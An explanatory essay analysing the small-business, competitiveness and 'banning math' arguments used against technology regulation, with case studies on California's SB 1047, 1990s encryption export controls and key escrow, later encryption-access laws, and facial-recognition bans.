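# Small-Business, Competitiveness and "Banning Math" Arguments in AI Policy

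## The three arguments and how they reach a legislature

Opponents of technology rules in the United States have relied on the same three arguments since the 1990s. The *small-business argument* is the claim that a rule will burden small firms most, whichever firms it was meant for. The *competitiveness argument* is the claim that a rule will move investment, jobs or technical leadership to another state or country. The *"banning math" argument* is the claim that software, encryption or an AI model is only mathematics, so restricting it is futile, absurd or a limit on speech. Opponents have used versions of these arguments in debates over encryption, facial recognition and pricing software, and now use them regularly in the debate over artificial intelligence.

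On 25 September 2024 Katy Noochlaor, who owns the Los Angeles restaurant Tuk Tuk Thai, urged California's governor, Gavin Newsom, to veto SB 1047. She said in a press release from Internet for Growth (2024) that generative AI (software that produces text or images on request) could help her staff with billing, invoicing and payroll, and that the bill "would force me to rely on the same old tedious tools". The bill, which placed no requirements on restaurants, called for extra safety checks on AI models that cost more than $100 million to train, according to DailyAI's *Whistleblowers criticize OpenAI's opposition to AI safety bill* (2024).

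Her worry still has some basis. If safety duties raise the price of a large model, or lead its developer to keep it out of California, a restaurant that uses the model pays more or loses access to it. Whether that was likely depends on the steps between the rule and its effect on the restaurant.

### The arguments step by step

The small-business argument runs roughly like this:

1. Complying with a rule costs money, and much of the cost does not shrink with the firm. A lawyer has to read the same statute for a company of ten as for a company of ten thousand.
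2. A large firm can spread that cost over more revenue.
3. Even a rule for large firms reaches small ones, because small firms buy from large ones, build on their products or hope to grow past the legal line.
4. So the rule thins out small competitors and protects the giants.

Anjney Midha, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), called SB 1047 a "disastrous regressive tax on AI innovation" in a16z's *SB 1047 what you need to know with Anjney Midha*. He expected most start-ups to relocate and large companies to use their "armies of lawyers and lobbyists" to shape the definitions in their favor.

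There is decent evidence that compliance burdens small firms more. The SBA Office of Advocacy, the federal office that studies small firms, reports in *Frequently Asked Questions About Small Business* (2026) that they earn $265 in revenue for every dollar they spend on federal paperwork, while large businesses earn $572. But most of that paperwork is tax forms, which nearly everyone files. When a rule exempts small firms, the dispute is about whether the burden on covered firms also reaches exempt ones. Noochlaor argues that it reaches them through the price and supply of a product she buys, and Midha argues that it reaches them through legal risk to people who build AI themselves.

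The competitiveness argument has a different starting point:

1. Leadership in the technology matters for prosperity and security, and a rival could take it.
2. Companies, engineers and investors can move.
3. The rule binds one jurisdiction and leaves its rivals free.
4. So the work shifts to the rivals, and any danger it carries develops out of the rule's reach.

OpenAI (2024), the developer of ChatGPT, made this case in a letter of 21 August to the bill's author, State Senator Scott Wiener. It wrote that SB 1047 would "lead California's world-class engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state", and it also mentioned keeping an advantage over China. California's loss of engineers is separate from a national loss to China, since an engineer who moves from San Francisco to Austin still works in the United States.

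OpenAI quoted a warning from Representative Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat, that companies might incorporate elsewhere "or simply not release models in California". Incorporating elsewhere avoids the law only if it applies based on where a company is based. If the law applies to doing business with Californians, the company has to give up the Californian market, which is much more expensive. A year later, in another letter about California's approach to AI, OpenAI (2025) asked its reader to imagine the Space Race if rules had slowed innovation in the state's aerospace industry. The analogy is vivid, but it doesn't measure how much any particular AI rule would slow anyone down.

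The "banning math" argument is shorter:

1. An encryption program or an AI model consists of numbers and operations on numbers.
2. Governments cannot contain mathematics, look ridiculous when they forbid it, and may violate free-speech rights when they stop people publishing it.
3. The same therefore goes for the program or the model.

Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of a16z, stated the "banning math" argument in a 2024 tweet: "Restricting AI means restricting math, software, and chips". Hays (2024), in *The CEO of Anthropic blasts VC Marc Andreessen's argument*, reported that Dario Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic, responded by asking a conference audience, "Isn't your brain just math?" He added that by this logic nobody should fear Hitler either. His point is that the argument proves too much. Anything a physicist can describe is math in this sense, and governments restrict plenty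 of such things.

Amodei's reply answers the claim that restricting a model is absurd, but not the claim that it is futile, because a published file is easy to copy whatever one calls it. Martin Casado, also of a16z, made the futility case in Fortune (2024). He grouped attempts to "regulate math" with back doors in phones and cryptography (deliberate weaknesses that let the authorities in) as policies that had failed every time. Yet he credited export restrictions on computer chips with limited but likely positive results. Andreessen's tweet groups chips with maths, but Casado's distinction seems right. One can accept that no government can recall a published file and still favour controls on hardware, or on what companies do with a model. a16z prefers rules on harmful use to rules on research and development, as Matt Perault, its head of AI policy, discussed in The Cognitive Revolution's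 *a16z on Protecting Little Tech*.

### Framing, and the pull of "small business"

Political scientists would say that Noochlaor's statement framed the debate over SB 1047. In the standard definition, from *Framing* (Entman, 1993), to frame an issue is "to select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them more salient". A full frame defines a problem, names its cause, makes a moral judgement and recommends a remedy. In the restaurant owner's statement, the problem is a small firm losing a useful tool, the cause is the bill, the judgement is that the bill is "anticompetitive" and the remedy is a veto.

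Entman's main illustration is an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. They told people that a disease would kill 600 and offered two programmes. The first would save 200 for certain. The second had a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody, which also averages 200 saved. Seventy-two percent chose the first. The researchers then described the same options in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die for certain. Under the second, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22 percent chose the first.

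A frame can be accurate, and nobody in that experiment lied. Frames work partly by leaving things out, and the press release left out the $100 million line. Supporters of a rule also use frames, for instance when they open with catastrophe and leave compliance costs until last. Entman also warned that finding a frame in a text does not show that it changed anyone's mind. People with firm views often resist frames.

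Small business is an unusually strong basis for framing an argument. In June 2026, 67 percent of Americans had a great deal or quite a lot of confidence in small business, while 20 percent had that much confidence in large technology companies, according to Gallup's *Confidence in U.S. Institutions Remains Near All-Time Low*. A large technology company therefore has an obvious reason to let a small one argue on its behalf. Politicians also know the appeal of the phrase "small business", which appeared in the Congressional Record more than 10,000 times in two years, according to WGBH's *Small businesses get big political hype* (2012). In that piece, the Republican pollster Frank Luntz explained that "the small-business owner is always the good guy in the movies".

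In *Outside the Big Box*, Kazee, Lipsky and Martin argue that this symbolic appeal helps small-business groups block legislation, perhaps more successfully than large firms' groups do. They also question whom the small-business groups represent. The National Federation of Independent Business (NFIB), the main lobby, polls its members and generally wants about 70 percent agreement before it lobbies, so it has some claim to speak for its members. But on the eve of the 2004 election, 95 percent of them planned to vote for George W. Bush, while 41 percent of all small-business owners voted for John Kerry.

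There is also statistical evidence from tax policy. In the Scholars Strategy Network's *How Mobilized Small Businesses*, Alexander Hertel-Fernandez and Theda Skocpol found that Democrats in Congress were more likely to support the Bush tax cuts of 2001 and 2003 if more people in their districts filed taxes as small firms. The pattern held after they controlled for past voting records and Bush's local popularity. Many of these firms were legal shells that wealthy people had set up to pay a lower tax rate. The study can't fully separate the appeal of the small-business label from the influence of constituents with money at stake, but either way the label covered people few voters would think of as small-business owners.

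The official definition is broad enough to allow this. For research, the SBA Office of Advocacy counts any independent business with fewer than 500 employees as small. By that definition, 36.2 million firms are small, 99.9 percent of the total, and 21,041 are large. About 82 percent of the small firms have no employees. For federal contracts and loans, the limits vary by industry and reach 1,500 workers or $47 million in revenue, as CSIS's *What SBA's New Size Standards Could Mean for Small Businesses* (2026) explains. In August 2026 the government proposed to raise those maximums.

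"Start-up" is looser still. The SBA Office of Advocacy uses the word for newly opened establishments, which would include a new dry cleaner. In technology politics it usually means a young, venture-backed company that plans to grow very large. a16z and its allies call such companies "Little Tech" to distinguish them from the largest technology firms. The American Innovators Network's *AI Entrepreneurs Need Champions in Congress* defines Little Tech as "American startups, entrepreneurs, and risk-takers", with no limit on size or funding. By these definitions, a laboratory with 400 staff and a billion dollars of investment is a small business and can be Little Tech. Tuk Tuk Thai is also a small business, but it buys its software from someone else, so a rule can hurt one of them without affecting the other.

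### From committee to governor

Most state bills follow a path similar to California's. A member introduces the bill in one chamber, and a committee on the subject holds a hearing and votes. If the bill would cost the state money, a fiscal committee usually votes too. The full chamber then votes, and the other chamber repeats the process. If the second chamber changes the text, the first must agree to the changes. The governor then signs or vetoes the bill. Legislatures can override a veto, which in California takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

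Committees are the easiest place to stop a bill because so few votes decide. Kazee and colleagues describe a case in Congress in 1994, when President Clinton's health plan depended on Representative Jim Slattery of Kansas. Slattery had promised to support a compromise, but he was running for governor and feared the state's small employers. He withdrew his support, and the bill never left the committee. Lobbyists also get wording changed in committee, so the small-business argument can succeed even when a bill passes, if it leads to an exemption.

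Before a floor vote, a bill's opponents lobby more widely. OpenAI sent copies of its letter to Newsom and the members of the State Assembly. R Street's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047* went to Wiener and the whole legislature, and warned of harm to both California's economy and American leadership in AI. After the vote, opponents turn to the governor. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce wrote to Newsom and cited the same letter from Congresswoman Lofgren that OpenAI had quoted. *Lies and deception*, Lovely's hostile account of a16z's campaign, reported that the firm hired one of Newsom's closest advisers as a lobbyist, urged voters to lobby against the bill and encouraged senior politicians to criticise it.

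After a law is signed, legislators can still amend it or delay its start date in a later session, as Colorado's did with its AI law, and by then most of the public has stopped watching.

Several kinds of organisation do this work. A trade association speaks for the companies in an industry that fund it, and its interest is usually easy to spot. A 501(c)(4), named after a section of the tax code, is a nonprofit that may lobby and generally doesn't have to name its donors. A super PAC may raise and spend unlimited money on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. It must disclose its donors, but if a 501(c)(4) gives it money, it lists the nonprofit and not the nonprofit's own donors. Its spending helps decide who will vote on next year's bills.

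"Astroturf" has no legal definition. The term describes organising and paying for a campaign while making it look like spontaneous public support. Internet for Growth is an initiative of the Interactive Advertising Bureau, a trade association, and disclosed this at the foot of the release that carried Noochlaor's statement. It described itself as representing over 2,000 small businesses in the first paragraph and credited the support of "hundreds" in the last. Reasonable people will differ on whether "astroturf" fits a trade association that recruits sympathetic spokespeople and discloses its sponsorship at the foot of a release. A disclosure can also be true but nearly useless. A line at the foot of the American Innovators Network's *Protecting California's Little Tech Innovators* reads "Paid for by American Innovators Network", which leaves open who pays the network.

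### Two legal devices: compute thresholds and preemption

Training an AI model means repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers until its output improves. A compute threshold is a legal line set at some number of the arithmetic operations this takes, commonly 10^26, above which duties apply. A chip that sustains 10^15 operations a second would take a little over 3,000 years to reach that threshold, and 100,000 such chips would take about twelve days. Legislators use thresholds to identify frontier models, the most capable of their time. Developers can estimate the number of operations before training starts, and only well-funded companies reach the threshold, which partly answers the small-business argument. But the number of operations is only a proxy for capability. Better methods produce equally capable models with fewer operations, so a fixed threshold gradually misses capable models,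 and as chips get cheaper, smaller firms cross it. A threshold in dollars avoids the second problem but relies on the developer's accounts. Regulating by operation count also leads to the "banning math" argument. A guest on a podcast that StationLM transcribed described the threshold in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI as a step towards regulating "fundamental math and computing power". That order required developers above the threshold to report to the government but did not forbid them to train anything.

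Preemption occurs when federal law overrides state law. It rests on the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, which makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land" (Sykes and Vanatko, *Federal Preemption*, Congressional Research Service, 2019). Under floor preemption, a federal law sets minimum requirements and stricter state laws survive. ChangeLab Solutions gives the example of the Clean Water Act, which lets states protect their water more strictly than federal law requires. Under ceiling preemption, states may not go further than the federal rule. Industry complains about a "patchwork" of differing state laws that one company must obey at the same time. A floor raises the weakest states' requirements but leaves the differences above it in place, so only a ceiling fully removes the patchwork. A ceiling also removes any extra protection states had added. Congress can also put a time limit on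 preemption. A bipartisan House draft of June 2026 would preempt state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

When judging any use of the three arguments, it helps to know who made the argument, whom the rule covered and what happened. Noochlaor, a restaurant owner, made the statement through an advertising trade association. The rule covered developers who spend over $100 million on a model, and Newsom vetoed it four days after the statement. The veto is the hardest of these facts to interpret because OpenAI, the Chamber, members of Congress and a16z's lobbyist were all pressing Newsom in the same few weeks, and the veto alone can't show which of them, if any, influenced him.

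## Encryption: export controls in the 1990s and access laws since

The three arguments were used together in the 1990s, when the computer industry opposed the United States government's efforts to keep its ability to read encrypted messages. The industry got most of what it wanted. Researchers have since interviewed several of the officials involved, so there is better evidence about which argument worked than there is for Newsom's veto of SB 1047.

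### What the government asked for

Encryption scrambles a message with a mathematical procedure that depends on a secret number, the key. The procedure can be public, but an eavesdropper without the key has to try every possible key. Computers write keys as strings of ones and zeros (bits), so each extra bit doubles the number of keys to try. In January 1997 this kind of attack broke a 40-bit key in three and a half hours, according to the Congressional Research Service's 2001 report *Encryption Technology*. With the same equipment, a 56-bit key would have taken 65,536 times as long, about 26 years, and a 128-bit key about 10^23 years. Equipment improved quickly, and before the end of the decade a network of nearly 100,000 PCs broke a 56-bit key in under a day, though nobody had publicly broken a 128-bit key.

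For most of the twentieth century, few people outside governments had strong encryption. That began to change in 1976, when Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman described public-key cryptography. Anyone can scramble a message with the public key, but only the owner of the linked private key can unscramble it, so two strangers can communicate privately without first agreeing on a secret. In 1991 the programmer Philip Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program that used the idea.

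In *Doomed to Repeat History?*, Kehl, Wilson and Bankston (2015) tell this history as open supporters of strong encryption. The police also had reason to worry about encryption. Two former prosecutors noted in the Federalist Society's *Encryption Technology* (1998) that Ramzi Yousef, who planned the 1993 World Trade Center bombing, kept encrypted computer files about terrorism. The FBI's director, Louis Freeh, told senators that widespread encryption without a way in for the police would "devastate our ability to fight crime and terrorism".

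The Clinton administration's answer was key escrow, in which someone other than the user keeps a spare copy of the key and hands it over when the police have legal authority. In April 1993 the White House announced the best-known version, a microchip for telephones called Clipper. It worked like this:

1. The chip scrambled a call with Skipjack, a strong procedure that the National Security Agency (NSA) had selected and kept secret.
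2. It also transmitted a block of data, the Law Enforcement Access Field, which officials could use to get at the key.
3. The government stored a copy of each chip's key in two halves, one with its standards agency, NIST, and one with the Treasury.
4. When the police had lawful authority, both agencies released their halves, and the police could listen.

Use of the Clipper chip was voluntary, but the administration planned to buy so many of the devices that the market would follow. Only two of the 320 public comments NIST received were favourable, and in a March 1994 poll 80 percent of Americans opposed the chip. A few months later Matt Blaze, a computer scientist at AT&T, showed that a user could disable the police access and keep the encryption. The administration then proposed that private companies hold the keys. In 1996 it renamed the idea "key recovery" and promoted it as a way to help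 people who lose their keys.

Export controls gave the government more influence over encryption, although they never limited what Americans could use at home. Until 1996 the State Department treated encryption programs as munitions and generally refused licences to export any with keys longer than 40 bits. Posting a program on the internet could count as exporting it. Most companies did not want to maintain two versions of a product, so they often sold the weak export version in the United States as well.

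At the end of 1996 the administration offered to let companies export products with keys of any length if they built in key recovery. For two years companies could also export 56-bit products without key recovery, provided they committed to developing it and showed progress every six months to renew their licences.

### Americans for Computer Privacy

American companies' main complaint was that foreign competitors did not have to meet these conditions. On 4 March 1998 more than 100 companies and associations launched Americans for Computer Privacy (ACP) to lobby against the export controls and compulsory key recovery. Its members included Microsoft, Intel and America Online, but also the National Rifle Association, Americans for Tax Reform and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil-liberties group.

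That summer ACP bought television commercials and web advertisements. In one line, it asked viewers whether they would give the government the keys to their safety deposit box. Web users could enter their ZIP code and get a message about contacting their representatives in Congress, according to InternetNews' *Ad Campaign Launched To Fight Encryption Limits*. ACP did not disclose what it spent, but it did publicise its corporate members, so "astroturf" seems too strong a word.

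The coalition relied mainly on the competitiveness argument. On the day of the launch, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a founding member of ACP, warned that "we will be exporting jobs rather than encryption technology" (CCIA, 1998). The Senate's Republican leader, Trent Lott, praised the advertisements in a speech, *Media Campaign Helps Inform Congressional Action on Encryption* (1998), and said over $60 billion and 200,000 jobs were at stake by 2000. He gave no source for these figures.

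The small-business argument was much less prominent. ACP's members included an American Small Business Alliance, which had a reasonable case, since a large company could afford a separate export version more easily than a small one. But intelligence officials worried least about small firms. Stewart Baker, the NSA's chief lawyer from 1992 to 1994, told Jarvis and Martin in *A Milestone in Encryption Control* that the NSA would gladly have accepted a world in which no company earning more than $10 million a year wrote encryption software, because it expected smaller companies to make mistakes that it could exploit. Exempting small firms from the controls would therefore have done little to hinder the NSA.

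Opponents also argued that the controls were futile because the mathematics was already public. Zimmermann told Congress in 1996 that stopping the spread of encryption was "like trying to legislate the tides and the weather". Wolfe, who taught computer security in New Zealand, wrote in a Cato Institute paper that anyone abroad could download the code for most of the popular strong encryption methods for free.

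The rules strengthened this argument because they covered a program on a disk but not the same program printed in a book. In March 1998 Network Associates, which had bought Zimmermann's company, announced that a Swiss firm had written its own version of PGP from the specifications in his published book. A Dutch firm sold the result under the PGP name. Network Associates had given the Swiss firm no technical help and believed it had broken no law.

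### The $96 billion estimate

The estimate opponents quoted most came from the Economic Strategy Institute, a Washington research group. In its report *Finding the Key*, published on 1 April 1998, Erik Olbeter and Christopher Hamilton estimated that the administration's policy would cost the American economy between $35 billion and $96 billion over five years. A compulsory key escrow system would raise the figure to $140 billion, according to the news item that McCullagh (1998) circulated as *Economic Strategy Institute puts price tag on crypto-regs*.

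Olbeter and Hamilton added up four kinds of loss:

- sales of encryption products that American companies would lose;
- slower growth in industries that depend on encryption;
- savings that businesses would miss by staying off the internet and other cheap networks;
- indirect effects on the rest of the economy.

Only the first of these is a lost sale in the ordinary sense. FreedomWorks' *Three Simple Steps Toward a Sound Encryption Policy* put the domestic market for encryption products at a little over $1 billion at the time, while even the low estimate implies losses of $7 billion a year. Most of the total therefore probably came from the wider effects, which are much harder to estimate.

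It is unclear who paid for the study. Gillogly (1998) reported in *White House encryption strategy would cost $35B* that Olbeter called it the first systematic calculation by an organisation outside the high-tech industry. That describes the institute but doesn't establish who funded or commissioned the work, and neither Gillogly nor McCullagh named a sponsor. Bill Gates and other chief executives released the software industry's own study, which estimated that key escrow would cost consumers billions of dollars a year.

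In September 1997, the Congressional Budget Office had estimated that compulsory key escrow would cost consumers $200 million to $2 billion a year. The institute's high estimate for escrow alone works out at $44 billion over five years, or nearly $9 billion a year, more than four times the budget office's upper figure. The two are not strictly comparable, because the institute counted effects on the whole economy. Nobody could check the institute's forecast against events, because Washington dropped most of the controls less than two years later.

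The government disputed the claim of lost business. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption*, a chapter in its annual report on export controls, reports 1,753 licence applications in fiscal 1998. The bureau approved 1,575 of them, worth about $2 billion, and denied 13, worth about $2 million. It returned the other 165, worth about $378 million, without acting on them. The low number of refusals is weak evidence against the claim, because a company that expected a refusal could sell a 40-bit version or not apply.

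In 1997 a survey found 656 foreign encryption products from 29 countries and 963 American ones. Opponents of the controls took the foreign products as proof that Washington had lost control, while the bureau took the American lead as proof that the controls did little harm. But the bureau conceded that some foreign producers used the American controls to market their own products.

### Congress and the courts

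In this fight, industry's allies were trying to pass a law, so they faced the obstacles that usually help opponents of regulation. Members introduced seven encryption bills in the Congress of 1997–98, and none became law. The main one was the Security and Freedom Through Encryption (SAFE) Act, from Representative Bob Goodlatte, a Virginia Republican, which would have relaxed the export controls and barred the government from requiring key escrow.

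By 1999 the SAFE Act had more than 250 sponsors, a majority of the House. Five committees approved five different versions. The versions from the Judiciary, Commerce and International Relations committees loosened export controls, while those from Armed Services and Intelligence gave the president more power to restrict exports. The House leadership never brought any of them to a vote. Senators tried to write the futility argument into law with the PROTECT Act. A sponsor explained at a U.S. Senate hearing that it would allow the export of strong encryption wherever foreign products of the same strength were generally available. The full Senate did not vote on it. Freeh's 1997 proposal to require key recovery in every encryption product made in or imported into the United States also failed.

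The courts considered a nearly literal version of the "banning math" argument. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in Berkeley, noticed that the export rules restricted encryption but allowed one-way hash functions, which check whether data has changed. He wrote a short program, Snuffle, that turned a hash function into an encryption method. The State Department told him that he needed a licence to publish both the program and the paper of analysis and equations describing it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, sponsored his lawsuit in 1995.

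Bernstein won in the trial court, and on 6 May 1999 a federal appeals court upheld the result by two votes to one. Judge Betty Fletcher (1999), in *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, wrote that cryptographers use source code, the form of a program that people write and read, "in much the same way that mathematicians use equations". The government had argued that code differs from other writing because it can control a machine. Fletcher replied that expression keeps its First Amendment protection even if it also has a useful function.

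The ruling was narrower than "code is speech" suggests. It concerned source code as cryptographers use it to share ideas, and Fletcher objected mainly to the licensing system. Officials had unlimited discretion, an application could wait indefinitely once it reached the president, and a rejected applicant could not go to court. A system with deadlines and judicial review might have survived. The court withdrew the opinion later in 1999 (IT Law Wiki, *Bernstein v. Dept. of Justice*), so it does not bind other courts.

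Other judges had disagreed. One dismissed a suit by the engineer Philip Karn, who wanted to export a disk with code from a book that he could export freely. Another ruled in July 1998, in a suit by the law professor Peter Junger, that a program is mainly functional and not expressive enough for protection.

### Why Washington gave way

The administration relaxed the controls in stages. In September 1998 it dropped the key-recovery condition for 56-bit products. On 16 September 1999 it announced that companies could export retail products with keys of any length after a technical review, except to seven countries that it accused of supporting terrorism. The rules that followed in January 2000 also allowed the export of source code that anyone could obtain without paying a royalty.

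Jarvis and Martin studied why key escrow failed. They approached 55 people and interviewed eleven, including officials, lobbyists and privacy campaigners. Most gave industry the most credit. Bruce McConnell, who had co-chaired the administration's committee on encryption, called industry "the strongest voice and the biggest factor". He also recalled that the briefing papers for senior officials never treated the court cases as material. Richard George of the NSA instead named the court rulings as the main cause. Baker thought that privacy groups could not have won alone but were formidable together with Silicon Valley.

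The sample is small, with eleven people recalling events from more than twenty years earlier, and several of them had professional reasons to think that lobbying works. But McConnell had been on the losing side and had no obvious motive to flatter the industry. His account also fits what foreign governments were doing. In 1997 the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, declined to endorse key escrow, and the European Commission rejected it as a threat to online commerce. After that, American companies would have been selling products with escrowed keys to customers whose own governments opposed escrow. Foreign products and foreign governments mattered largely because they made the competitiveness argument believable, though they are sometimes listed as separate causes.

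The argument was believable but had not been closely tested. Jim Dempsey, who had lobbied against escrow, said that it became almost immovable "whether that argument was true or not". Baker complained that "nobody looked too closely" at it. He thought that escrow might have been sold abroad if, for example, Turkey had held the keys for products sold there.

Competitiveness probably decided the fate of key escrow. The evidence that it also decided the export rules is weaker, and the interviews did not cover them. In the five months before the September 1999 announcement, Bernstein won his appeal, a survey found more than 800 foreign encryption products, five House committees finished work on the SAFE Act, and a presidential advisory group recommended allowing 128-bit exports. Timing alone cannot show how much each of these influenced the decision. The exemption for free source code looks more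 like a concession to people such as Bernstein than to Microsoft, though industry had also asked for it.

Kehl and colleagues argue that events proved the winners right, because online banking and shopping grew on top of strong encryption. The old controls also did some lasting damage. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could force some browsers and websites to use the weak export-grade keys of the 1990s, which the software still supported, and then steal passwords. Baker argues that the NSA was right too, since terrorists and other criminals now use encryption that nobody can break. The NSA did not simply accept defeat, and documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 described its secret programme to insert weaknesses into commercial encryption systems.

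### Australia and the laws of mathematics

In July 2017 Australia's prime minister, Malcolm Turnbull, proposed a law requiring internet companies to help the police read messages, as telephone companies had to. When a reporter asked whether the laws of mathematics would defeat such a law, Turnbull replied that they were "very commendable" but that "the only law that applies in Australia is the law of Australia". The cryptographer Bruce Schneier (2017) joked in *Australia Considering New Law Weakening Encryption* that Turnbull would next try to legislate that pi equals 3.2.

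Turnbull's remark was clumsy, but his position was not absurd. Although Parliament cannot make a secure procedure insecure, it can forbid a company to offer a messaging service on which only the users hold the keys. Turnbull, quoted in Techdirt's *Aussie Prime Minister Says The Laws Of Math Don't Apply In Australia*, said he wanted "lawful access" and not a back door, by which he meant a flaw that the developer doesn't know about. His critics answered that any deliberate way in is a weakness that others may find. This is a strong objection about security, and calling encryption mathematics adds little to it.

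Schneier also made the futility argument, that competent criminals would switch to another app. EFF agreed, but described how access laws could still affect everyone else. If enough countries passed them, more apps would weaken their encryption, and ordinary users would hesitate to leave an app that all their contacts used. Whether such laws help the police depends on how many criminals are competent enough to switch.

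Turnbull lost office in August 2018, but his successor's government continued with the plan, and Parliament passed the Assistance and Access Act that December. The act allows the attorney-general to order a company to build a new capability to help investigators, but forbids orders that would make it introduce a "systemic weakness" into its encryption. That limit partly addresses the critics' concerns, though it leaves room to argue about when creating a way into one suspect's phone weakens the security of everyone's phones.

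### The European Union and Britain

The European Commission had opposed key escrow in 1997, but in May 2022 it proposed a regulation under which authorities could order messaging services to detect child abuse images. The proposal included services with end-to-end encryption, where only the sender and recipient hold the keys. One way to comply is client-side scanning, in which software on the phone computes a fingerprint of each image, compares it with a list of known illegal images and reports any match. The software can do this before the phone encrypts the image, which leaves the encryption itself unchanged, so the "banning math" argument has little force against it.

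Opponents, who nicknamed the plan "chat control", objected mainly on privacy and security grounds. They argued that a scanner that looks for one kind of image can look for others, and that scanning treats every user as a suspect. These arguments had considerable success. The European Parliament's negotiating position of November 2023 exempted end-to-end encrypted services, and in November 2025 the member governments dropped compulsory scanning from their position but kept voluntary scanning.

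Britain went further with the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, which lets the home secretary issue secret technical capability notices requiring companies to maintain the ability to help with investigations. Apple cannot provide this help for most iCloud data protected by its Advanced Data Protection feature, because only users' devices hold the encryption keys. After receiving a notice, Apple withdrew the feature for British users in February 2025. It also brought a claim against the government before the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears certain national security cases.

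Apple's response was a milder version of the withdrawal that opponents of SB 1047 had warned about. It removed one feature, which mostly hurt its British customers, but kept selling phones in Britain. When a market is valuable, withdrawing a product may be a more realistic threat than leaving.

The government refused for almost two years to confirm that the notice existed, saying that confirmation would damage national security. Apple and the campaign groups Privacy International and Liberty replied that courts should work in public and that the notice's existence was already obvious. On 19 November 2026 the tribunal sided with them, and the judges, Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026), confirmed that the government "has given Apple a technical capability notice". They said that "anyone with even a passing interest" already knew, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *UK can't keep its Apple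 encryption order secret, tribunal rules*.

That ruling was about secrecy, not jobs or mathematics. The tribunal has not yet considered whether the notice is lawful, and the government has not published its contents. According to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026), the parties are working towards a full hearing in the first half of 2027, and Apple still offered the feature outside Britain on 21 November. Some still make the economic case against weakening encryption, including Mortimer and Gladwin (2024) in *Backdoors and Balance Sheets*, a paper for the Progressive Policy Institute, a Washington think tank.

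## Facial recognition: city bans and the Illinois biometric law

Export controls on encryption were federal, so the industry fought them in Washington. The fight over facial recognition has mostly taken place in city councils, county legislatures and state capitals. The competitiveness argument has much less force there, because a ban in a city like Baltimore raises little concern about falling behind China. Opponents of local bans talked instead about convenience, local businesses and, above all, crime.

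### Checking a face and searching for one

Facial recognition software turns a picture of a face into a list of numbers, called a template, and measures how similar two templates are. If the similarity exceeds a threshold the operator has chosen, the software reports a match.

Verification compares a face with one stored template. A phone does this when it checks whether the person holding it is its owner, who normally knows about the check and wants it. Identification compares a face with every template in a database. A shop does this when it checks each customer against a list of suspected shoplifters, and the customers may not know it is happening.

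Errors matter more when software searches a list than when it verifies one person's identity. If the software wrongly matches two strangers once in 100,000 comparisons, a stranger has a 1 in 100,000 chance of passing a verification check. But if a shop compares each customer with a list of N people and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false match per customer is 1 − (1 − 0.00001)^N. With 10,000 people on the list, that is about 9.5 percent, so a shop with 2,000 customers a day who are not on the list would get about 190 false alerts. The shop can raise the threshold for a match, but then it misses more of the people on its list. These numbers are only an illustration, but they show why software described as "99 percent accurate" can work very well for unlocking phones and very badly for searching watchlists.

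The rules also differ in whom they bind. A ban on government use applies to the police and other public agencies. A supplier may lose a contract, but a shop has no new rule to follow. The small-business argument applies only to bans on business use, because only those can burden small firms directly.

### San Francisco and Portland

San Francisco banned its own agencies from using facial recognition in May 2019. Supervisor Aaron Peskin's ordinance did not cover security at homes or private businesses, but the police union wrote in a form letter for its supporters that residents and businesses needed to be consulted, according to Biometric Update's *San Francisco police rally opposition to proposed law*. The letter's main complaint was that the ordinance would bury the police in bureaucracy. Peskin said police opposition had already defeated a similar proposal in the State Senate.

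The companies that sell the technology also objected. Biometric Update's *Biometrics industry groups blast San Francisco decision and process* reported that after the vote the International Biometrics + Identity Association (IBIA), a trade association, called for repeal and said the ban rested on "a blanket hypothetical assertion of potential harm". The complaint about missing evidence was fair to raise, but the association was defending sales to government and could not cite any small shops that the ban would hurt.

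Portland, Oregon, went further on 9 September 2020, banning the use of facial recognition by the city and, from January 2021, by private businesses in places open to the public. The Security Industry Association (SIA), a trade association of more than 1,100 companies that sell security products, argued that the ban would make it harder for businesses to protect their workers, customers and property. Its chief executive, Don Erickson, also linked this concern to the "social unrest" in Portland that year, so his argument was already more about safety than innovation.

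Councilwoman Jo Ann Hardesty said that the council would revisit the ban once independent testers had confirmed that the technology was not racially biased. SIA replied that such technology already existed, citing the standards agency NIST's finding of "undetectable" differences between demographic groups in the best systems. That was accurate, but the same NIST study found that many other systems produced false matches 10 to 100 times more often for some groups than for others, and nothing required Portland shops to use the best ones. Portland's business ban was still a model for New York campaigners in August 2026 (Guerrero 2026, *Fearing Threat to Immigrants, Advocates Push for New Regulations on Facial Recognition*).

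### Baltimore's temporary ban

In Baltimore, Councilmember Kristerfer Burnett proposed a ban that covered residents, businesses and most city agencies. On 26 May 2021 four organisations sent the council committee a joint letter against it, which SIA published as *SIA Coalition Letter Expressing Concerns With Banning Consumer Use of Facial Recognition* (2021). They listed more than a dozen uses that they said the city would outlaw, including faster, contactless payment in shops, purchase verification and cash machine security at banks, and remote checks of identity documents for online sellers and gig workers. They also listed baby monitors, hotel check-in and devices that help blind people recognise their friends.

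The signatories were three industry-funded trade associations (SIA, the Consumer Technology Association and the XR Association) and the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank whose supporters have included large technology companies. The XR Association represents makers of virtual-reality headsets, and its founders include Google and Sony. The four said they represented a network of businesses in the Baltimore region and nationwide, but no Baltimore shop or bank signed in its own name. They gave no estimate of how many local firms used any of the products on the list.

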